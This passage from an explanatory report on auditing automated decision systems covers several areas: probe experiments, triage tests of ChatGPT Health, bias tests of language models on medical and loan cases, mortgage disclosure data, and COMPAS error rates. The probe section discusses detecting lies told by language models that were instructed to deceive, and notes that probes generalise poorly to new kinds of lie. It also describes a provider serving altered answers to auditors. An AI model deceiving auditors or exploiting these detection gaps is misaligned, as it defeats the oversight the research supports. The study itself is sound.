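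Related methods reduce the auditor's work. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), the model's owner does most of the evaluation and the auditor checks its claim. To distinguish two error rates one percentage point apart, an auditor needs on the order of 10,000 evaluations when working alone, but on the order of 100 with the owner's help. This would save the most work where experts have to judge each answer, as in medicine. The auditor still has to collect about as many real cases as when working alone, and the owner must not change the model during the procedure.

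### Trading access for queries

An auditor who lacks one resource may be able to compensate with another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, the number of queries it had, and its size, which served as a proxy for computing power.

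The audited models were also neural networks, which compute an answer in stages called layers. The lowest level of access gave the probe only the final answer. The next level added a numerical score behind the answer, and further levels added the values inside the hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.

| | Estimating an approval gap | Detecting altered answers | Detecting lies |
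|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Training material | Synthetic data, 5 inputs | Synthetic data, 5 inputs | Existing public models |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
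| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

The researchers ran each combination 64 times. Their charts show the best run on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

More queries improved the gap estimates most. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, going from the fewest queries to the most cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because an approval gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can see without access to the internals. The finding about probe size applies only to this method of estimation, since an auditor who subtracts one approval rate from another needs hardly any computing power. The researchers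 also trained the probe on 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, and a real auditor has no such collection.

In the second task, the provider reported either the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input, and the probe had to tell which. A probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size and the number of queries. This agrees with the proof about single interfaces. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, for a total of about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer made many mistakes. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement. Goyal and colleagues did not give the probe any comparison queries or customer records, so the experiment does not show whether these would work better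 than access to internals.

The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took existing transcripts in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
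| Reply without hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer added | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The table shows average AUROC. A probe with access to one of the model's hidden layers did slightly better using 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where it kept improving with access to deeper layers.

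These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. The researchers tested the same probes on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, gave a different answer from their usual one under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves in a game. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For changed answers, the AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, and access to hidden layers often had the same effect for changed answers. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, an auditor who validated a lie detector on one kind of lie could trust it far too much.

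### Whether query access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which small change to an input would affect the output most, instead of searching for it with many queries. With a simple credit scorecard, the auditor could see directly whether the score uses the postcode. The auditor can also train a language model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. Documents may also show that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data, which suggests particular biases to test for. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm if it leads the public or a regulator to trust a system without good reason.

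Providers object that such access would expose trade secrets. In response, the paper proposes that auditors either run their tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors would follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

Cen and Alur instead argue that query access is the minimum an auditor needs. An auditor cannot determine how the finished model behaves from training data or design documents alone, but can definitively attribute an answer to the system that gave it. Queries also reveal less of a company's technology, and an auditor can reuse the same test after a developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, for example to judge a developer's intentions, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

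The two positions are compatible, since something can be necessary without being sufficient, but in practice they differ over how readily an auditor should get more than queries. Cen and Alur claim too much when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. The proof about single interfaces shows that this guarantee fails if the provider controls the audit connection and knows who is using it. The auditor can attribute the answers to whatever system produced them, but needs other evidence that customers use the same system. An auditor who receives a copy of the model needs this evidence too. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work.

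The experiments by Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, give each side some support. The results on approval gaps favour the view that queries can be enough, provided the answers are genuine. Those on altered answers favour Casper and colleagues, because the probe was useless when it could see only the prediction. The lie-detector results only partly support deeper access, since one layer brought most of the benefit, which often did not extend to new kinds of lie. The first two sets of results come from small synthetic classifiers with five inputs, so they may not hold for a real credit or medical model. The experiments also did not test further training, searches that use a model's internals, or access to documents and training data, which make up much of the case for deeper access.

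## Language models tested with written medical and loan cases

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to text with text. An outsider with only query access can test one by describing a patient or a borrower and asking for a decision. This is harder than testing a credit scorecard because the auditor can word the same case in countless ways, and the model may answer the same words differently the next time.

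### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began a three-day test of its advice on how urgently someone needs care, known as triage. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as "ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations".

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases, changing the patient's race (white or Black) and sex. Some variants also included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious, or an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 prompts once.

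The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians who co-wrote the study set the correct levels by rating each case independently, using published clinical guidelines. Their agreement was close, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main error rates come from the other half, where only one level was correct.

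Of 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (under-triage). Of 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, 83 (65%) recommended more care than necessary (over-triage). Most of these suggested a routine appointment, and none sent the patient to the emergency department. Accuracy was higher for the two middle levels of urgency, at 93% and 77%. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13% of responses with a misleading remark and 3% without one.

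The researchers used the same website as ordinary users, so OpenAI had no separate audit connection on which to give different answers.

### Six emergencies

The 64 emergency responses covered only an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The team also tested four textbook emergencies. The study's supplement gives the results for each illness.

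| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 17% instead of 52%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the illnesses instead of sampling them from real use. The usual formula gives the 52% a margin of error of 12 points, but it assumes 64 independent cases. One reviewer made a related objection in the study's peer review file, arguing that if the variants barely affect the answers, the researchers have not really tested the model 960 times.

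The test shows that, on those dates and with that wording, ChatGPT Health repeatedly failed to send this asthma patient to the emergency department.

The team also checked when a banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For another patient, however, the banner appeared more often with test results (16 variants) than without (7). An auditor can find this inconsistency through queries, but would probably need to see how OpenAI triggers the banner to explain it.

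### The wording of the test

The prompts told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and choose a single letter for the level of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that this design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said it built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

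Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their prompts were, if anything, easier than real ones because they contained complete, well-organised information. They cite research in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the wording. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four formats, and two language models converted the free-text answers into the four levels of urgency.

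| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The format changed overall accuracy by less than six points but greatly changed under-triage of the emergencies. With the patient-style wording, every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, but the two models that converted the answers into triage levels placed this advice at the 24-to-48-hour level. For ketoacidosis without test results, the tested models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. A real user could report the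 reading and get firmer advice, but a single-message test does not allow for that follow-up.

Free-text answers can also look better than multiple-choice ones. In a separate experiment with an asthma case the team had written, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also disagreed that the original asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If the physician is right, most of the reported under-triage would not count as under-triage. But this is one physician's opinion, and three physicians working from guidelines had agreed on the original rating.

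The format cannot explain the whole result either. When the six models received the original prompt for asthma with test results, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 variants, and its answer to the exact variant the other models received was also not urgent enough. Since the wording was the same, this difference probably comes from the model behind ChatGPT Health or its settings. The asthma case without test results was hard for every model, and the six chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs.

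### Patients who differ only in background

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the urgent and emergency cases. But the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the test could not rule out a serious gap.

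Mahmud Omar and colleagues had found differences between groups in a much larger test of other models, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a release from Mount Sinai, the New York institution that ran the study. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the backgrounds varied in race, income, housing and gender identity, among other things.

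The models sometimes changed their recommendations on urgency, tests or treatment when only the patient's background changed. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments several times more often for some groups.

The 1.7 million recommendations average about six for each model and version of a case. That volume makes the measured differences precise, but the number of underlying cases matters more for judging whether the pattern extends beyond a few illnesses. The study used 1,000 cases, far more than the 30 scenarios in the ChatGPT Health test.

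A consistent difference in a model's answers between two backgrounds can be appropriate. A homeless patient, for example, may need a different discharge plan, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge which differences are justified.

The study also does not show that any patient received worse care. Doctors may reject a model's recommendation, and a hospital's own version may work differently. OpenAI has a separate product for healthcare organisations, which it describes in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026). Instructions alone can also change a model's accuracy. In a test they ran only once, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician, and its accuracy on the 60 vignettes reached 90%, compared with 74% to 87% in the four formats without that instruction.

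### Loan files from different neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used paired queries to test four language models on mortgage decisions. Each pair used data from real US applications and contained two financially identical versions, one from a white neighbourhood and one from a minority neighbourhood. The models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, including one adapted for finance. Three of the four denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

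The experiment varied the neighbourhood but not the applicant's race, so it directly tested a proxy for race. With this method, an auditor can test only the proxies they already suspect.

The models also had to give a reason for each denial. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap in denials, and under some conditions widened it. The instructions also widened the gap in how often the models gave the reason "Other", which is vague and hard for an applicant to contest. An auditor who counted only approvals and denials would have missed this difference in reasons. The models' reasons were a poor match for those of real lenders.

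The 20.6-point gap is the largest in the experiment and is not an estimate of the gap at any lender. A lender might use another model, leave the neighbourhood out of the file, or have a loan officer review each denial. To find out how real applicants fare, an auditor would need to test a lender's own set-up on the mix of applications that lender receives.

### Repeated runs and new versions

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so one answer may not be typical. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma prompt 25 times and required it to answer with a letter each time. It chose the emergency department, the correct answer, in 4 runs and a less urgent level in the other 21. An auditor who asked only once would have had a 16% chance of recording the correct answer.

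Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so small differences between variants are hard to interpret. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight variants with a white patient and four of eight with a Black patient. If race had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 28% of the time. Repeating the prompts would show whether the difference persists in this case, but an auditor would need more cases to learn about other patients.

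The provider may also replace the model. The January test used a version of ChatGPT Health based on gpt-5-mini. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model that OpenAI said was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the rollout of the health service to US users. The January error rates may therefore be out of date.

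*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later tested answers to questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%). The rate was 16% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for xAI's Grok 4.1. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5 runs from about 2% to 19%.

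The two tests used different cases and different prompts, so their under-triage rates of 52% and 8% do not show that OpenAI reduced under-triage. A fair comparison would run each of the January prompts, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published, several times on the current service.

### What usage logs would add

The journal's editors recommended that Ramaswamy and colleagues add data on actual use, but the team had none. One reviewer expected people in a real emergency to call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The team answered that some people would still ask a chatbot, and that even rare failures could cause harm at a large scale.

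An auditor who knows only the share of emergencies a chatbot under-triages cannot work out how many such errors it makes, because the number also depends on how many conversations concern an emergency. Suppose a chatbot under-triages 10% of emergencies and handles a million health conversations. It makes 100 such errors if one conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency, and 1,000 if one in 100 does. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but an auditor cannot tell from that figure how many have an emergency.

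Logs would show how people described their symptoms, whether the chatbot asked for missing details, what it finally advised and which version was running. An auditor could draw a random sample and ask physicians to judge the advice. Most conversations would not concern emergencies, so the auditor would also need to search for those that do and check how many the search missed.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI monitored live traffic and found that health answers flagged for possible factual errors fell by 71% over two months. Outsiders cannot verify this without the underlying conversations and the rules for flagging them. The figure is also weak evidence about triage, since an answer can be factually correct and still advise a patient to wait too long.

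Even complete logs usually end when the user closes the chat, so they don't show whether the user followed advice to go to hospital or wait at home. To find out whether the advice harmed anyone, an auditor would have to link the conversations to medical records. A lender's logs would show which files the model received, what it recommended and whether a loan officer followed the recommendation, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

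## Mortgage decisions studied from public loan records

Federal law requires mortgage lenders to report their decisions, so outsiders can study millions of real ones. They cannot freely test the underwriting software behind most US mortgages with invented loan files, as they can with a language model.

### What lenders report and what the public sees

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), lenders report the loans they make, the applications they deny and those that applicants withdraw. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), this reporting is meant to show whether lenders meet their communities' housing needs, guide public investment and help identify discrimination. The records include applicants' race and ethnicity, which auditors of other kinds of lending often have to estimate.

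For decades the records lacked the figures that matter most to an underwriter. Since 2018, under a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, lenders have had to report the applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The public can see only part of this information.

| Status | Fields |
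|---|---|
| Public | Lender, income, race, ethnicity, sex, census tract, loan-to-value ratio, decision, reasons for denial |
| Public, but partly or wholly as ranges | Age, loan amount, number of units, debt-to-income ratio |
| Reported to the government but withheld | Credit score, result from the underwriting software, property address, dates of application and decision |
| Not reported | Applicant's name, full credit history |

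The Housing Assistance Council's *HMDA data available to public* (2019) lists the withheld fields, and National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues Final Guidance on HMDA Data* (2018) gives most of the ranges. The CFPB (2019) chose the fields by weighing applicants' privacy against the purposes of disclosure.

For 2026, the CFPB exempts banks, savings associations and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less from reporting their loan data. A March 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, told the agency to consider raising that threshold for smaller banks, which would remove more decisions from the record. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *CFPB eyes TRID changes that could reshape closing disclosures* that the agency's July request for information covered another part of the order, the disclosures borrowers receive at closing. By then, analysts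 were using the 2025 records, according to HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (2026).

### The Markup's analysis of 2019 applications

In 2021 the news organisation The Markup used newly public debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios to test a common defence of lenders, that such figures would explain racial gaps in denials. Martinez (2021) describes the method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. The reporters took 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional mortgages (loans without government insurance) to buy a home the applicant would live in. They kept only applications that ended in a loan or a denial.

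They then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor relates to the odds of denial while holding the others fixed. The model had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, property value and the two ratios. Compared with similar white applicants, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants, 1.7 times for Native Americans, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants.

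These figures are odds ratios, although The Markup described them as how many "times as likely" lenders were to deny each group. The odds of denial are the number of denials divided by the number of approvals. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a denial rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times as high. The difference is small here but grows with the ratio. The odds ratio was 45.6 for applicants whose debt payments took at least half their income, compared with those who had little debt. If lenders denied 5% of the low-debt applicants, multiplying the odds by 45.6 would give a denial rate of 71% for the high-debt applicants, while multiplying the rate itself would give an impossible 228%.

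The reporters also ran the model for the 72 lenders with at least 5,000 such applications. It gave usable results for only 30, and 26 of these showed statistically significant racial disparities. Seven lenders had odds ratios of at least 2 for Black or Latino applicants.

Trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association added, in the *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, that regulators had warned against using HMDA denial gaps alone to assess fair lending. The objection about credit was serious because, according to Martinez, the median credit score among applicants for conventional loans within the standard size limits was 724 for Black applicants and about 35 points higher for white applicants. One of the seven lenders, Fairway, said its analysis controlled for credit and found no significant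 disparities, but nobody could check that against the public file.

### How a missing variable creates a gap

The invented lender below treats the groups alike when credit scores are high but is somewhat harsher on group B when scores are low. All applicants have the same income and debts.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: denied | Group B: applicants | Group B: denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit score | 800 | 40 (5%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
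| Low credit score | 200 | 60 (30%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) |

An auditor without the scores sees a gap of 9.5 percentage points in denial rates between applicants who look identical. If the lender had applied group A's denial rate at each score level to group B, it would still have denied 175 people in group B, or 17.5%. Different treatment therefore accounts for 2 points of the gap, and the difference in scores accounts for the other 7.5.

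Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In this example, it equals the effect of a low credit score on the denial rate multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common low scores are. A low score raises the denial rate by 25 points in group A, and low scores are 30 points more common in group B, so the bias is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. More applications would not remove the bias, so the size of The Markup's sample did not address the objection about credit scores.

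### The confidential records

Researchers inside the Federal Reserve can use the withheld fields. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Its sample was broader than The Markup's, covering refinancing and government-backed loans as well as conventional purchase loans.

They also had the recommendations of three automated underwriting systems, run by the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, and by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. These systems estimate the risk of default and check whether a loan meets the programme's rules. They are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, The Markup said that nobody outside Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew exactly which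 factors their systems used or how they weighted them. Fannie Mae does publish a list of factors, but not the formula.

Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows the gap in denial rates from white applicants in percentage points, first without controls, then among applicants with the same automated recommendation, and then with added controls for credit score, both ratios, income, loan amount, county and lender.

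| Controls | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation and all other controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A separate calculation, which includes applications that never went through one of the three systems, shows how much the newer fields matter. The Black-white gap starts at 11.6 points and falls to 8.4 with controls that were available before 2018, such as income and loan amount. Adding the credit score lowers it to 5.0, and then adding the two ratios lowers it to 3.2. The Markup had the ratios but not the score, and the researchers do not report results for that combination, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how far The Markup's estimates would have fallen with the score included.

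Missing variables can also hide a gap. In the same calculation, the Asian-white gap rises from 1.2 to 3.5 points once the researchers control for the older fields. Asian applicants had higher incomes on average, so their denial rate should have been lower.

### What the remaining two points mean

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that 2 points overstates disparate treatment by race, because lenders also see information that HMDA does not record, such as cash reserves.

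Part of their evidence comes from the automated systems, which recommended denial for Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than for white applicants who looked the same in the confidential records. Since the systems cannot use race, they must have been responding to other differences between the applicants. However, the gap was zero for Hispanic applicants and 0.2 points for Asian applicants, so the systems' recommendations do little to explain why lenders denied those groups more often.

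The researchers also compared lenders by how strict they were with white applicants. The remaining Black-white gap was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. They infer that strict lenders set tougher standards on the unrecorded factors and that Black applicants meet these standards less often. Stricter lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often, even at similar credit scores and debt levels, which suggests that the extra standards measure risk. But a lender that refuses more people makes more borderline decisions in which bias could play a part, so the pattern does not rule out discrimination.

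Lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Those reasons may be accurate, but an incomplete application can itself result from unequal treatment if lenders give some applicants less help with paperwork. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays.

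A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s, which also had detailed credit data, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues read the fall from that level to between 1 and 2 points as progress in fair lending, and they kept their main findings when the *Journal of Finance* published their study in 2025. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) also used the expanded records and found that gaps shrank after they controlled for creditworthiness, but they describe the remaining gaps as "economically meaningful". The two descriptions are compatible because 2 points is less than a quarter of the original 9.1 but amounts to about 13,500 denials across the 676,171 applications from Black applicants in the Federal Reserve sample.

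### Controlling for too much

Controlling for more variables can hide discrimination, because discrimination affects some of those variables. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, with the same pay and debts, and denies everyone whose recorded debt-to-income ratio exceeds a limit. In each group, 10 applicants are actually over the limit. For another 20 applicants in group B, loan officers leave out overtime pay that they would have counted for group A, which pushes the recorded ratios over the limit. The lender then denies 10 applicants in group A and 30 in group B. An auditor who compares applicants with the same recorded ratio finds no gap, because the lender applies the same limit to both groups.

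Bhutta and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the income lenders recorded with the income borrowers reported in the survey. Minority borrowers were no more likely than white borrowers to report a higher income than the lender had recorded. But the survey covers only people who got a mortgage, so it cannot show how lenders recorded the income of applicants they denied.

The automated recommendation is also a control of this kind. If an underwriting system gives too much weight to a factor that is more common among Black applicants but predicts default poorly, the harm appears in its recommendations. Comparing applicants with the same recommendation removes that harm from the result. The final 2-point gap therefore mostly reflects what lenders did beyond the software's advice and does not test the software itself. The systems recommended denial for 14% of Black applicants and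 5% of white applicants, and an outsider cannot tell from the records how much of that difference default risk would justify.

The Markup's model had a similar weakness, because it included the white share of the neighbourhood's population. If lenders avoided minority neighbourhoods, the model would attribute some of the effect to the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's race. This control could make discrimination look smaller than it was, while the lack of credit scores could make it look larger.

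A low credit score can reflect past discrimination, for example when someone lost a job because of it and then missed payments. An auditor testing whether a lender treats equally risky applicants alike should control for the score, but the measured gap then excludes the effect of that earlier discrimination.

### Comparing default rates

Some critics of The Markup preferred an outcome test, which compares how often approved borrowers from each group default. The reasoning is that if a lender holds Black applicants to a tougher standard, the Black borrowers it approves should default less often than white borrowers. The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank, argued in a letter to the US housing department that equal default rates after adjusting for risk would be evidence of fair underwriting. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, ran such a test in reply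 to The Markup. According to NC SPIN's opinion column *Mortgage discrimination claims are bunk*, they found that risk-adjusted default rates were the same or higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The column concluded that there was no evidence of systematic discrimination.

Coots and colleagues showed that average default rates can differ between groups even if a lender applies one standard to everyone. When the groups have different mixes of risk, the averages can also make a discriminating lender look generous. The lender below accepts a default risk of up to 10% from group A but only up to 8% from group B.

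| Approved borrowers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (2% risk) | 900 | 500 |
| Close to the limit | 100 (10% risk) | 500 (8% risk) |
| Expected defaults | 28 | 50 |
| Average default rate | 2.8% | 5.0% |

The lender would refuse a group B applicant with a 9% risk of default but accept a group A applicant with the same risk. Group B's borrowers still default more often overall, so an auditor who compared only average default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender had been easier on them. The difference in standards shows only among borrowers close to the lender's risk limit for their group, where group B has the lower default rate.

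Equal default rates after adjusting for risk do not show that a lender held both groups to the same standard. If the auditor could measure each borrower's risk perfectly, borrowers with the same risk would default equally often in both groups, whatever risk limit the lender set for each group. To compare borrowers near the limit, the auditor would need to know which approvals were close calls, but the public file contains neither credit scores nor repayments.

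Bhutta and colleagues raise two further problems. First, defaults are a poor measure of what a lender earns from a mortgage, because the government often bears the loss and some groups repay early more often than others. Second, outcome tests are designed to find lenders that turn away profitable borrowers out of prejudice. A lender that uses race to predict default but applies the same predicted-risk limit to everyone could pass even a perfect comparison of borrowers near the limit, even though its use of race would be disparate treatment.

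## COMPAS: court records, scores and rearrests without the model

In the best-known audit of a criminal-justice tool, the auditors had scores and outcomes, which the public mortgage records lack, but not the formula. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. According to ProPublica, the tool's developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), named some of the factors in the formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

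### From a records request to error rates

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores through a records request to a sheriff's office in Florida, which has strong open-records laws. The request produced the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

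The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had a wrong match. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The main comparison included 7,214 people, and the reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

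| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose to about three to one.

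ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age band, sex, criminal record, type of charge and later arrests. That figure applies only to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony, with no earlier offences and no later arrest. In ProPublica's regression, he has a 26% chance of a medium or high score if he is Black and an 18% chance if he is white. With five earlier offences, the chances are 57% and 45%, so the relative difference shrinks from 45% to 26%.

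### Why both sides could be right

In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that COMPAS was equally accurate for Black and white defendants and that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's figures largely support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because the measures they used cannot all be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

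A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every flagged person who reoffends, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

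FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people. In both, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of flagged people reoffend.

| | Half reoffend | 30% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
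| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
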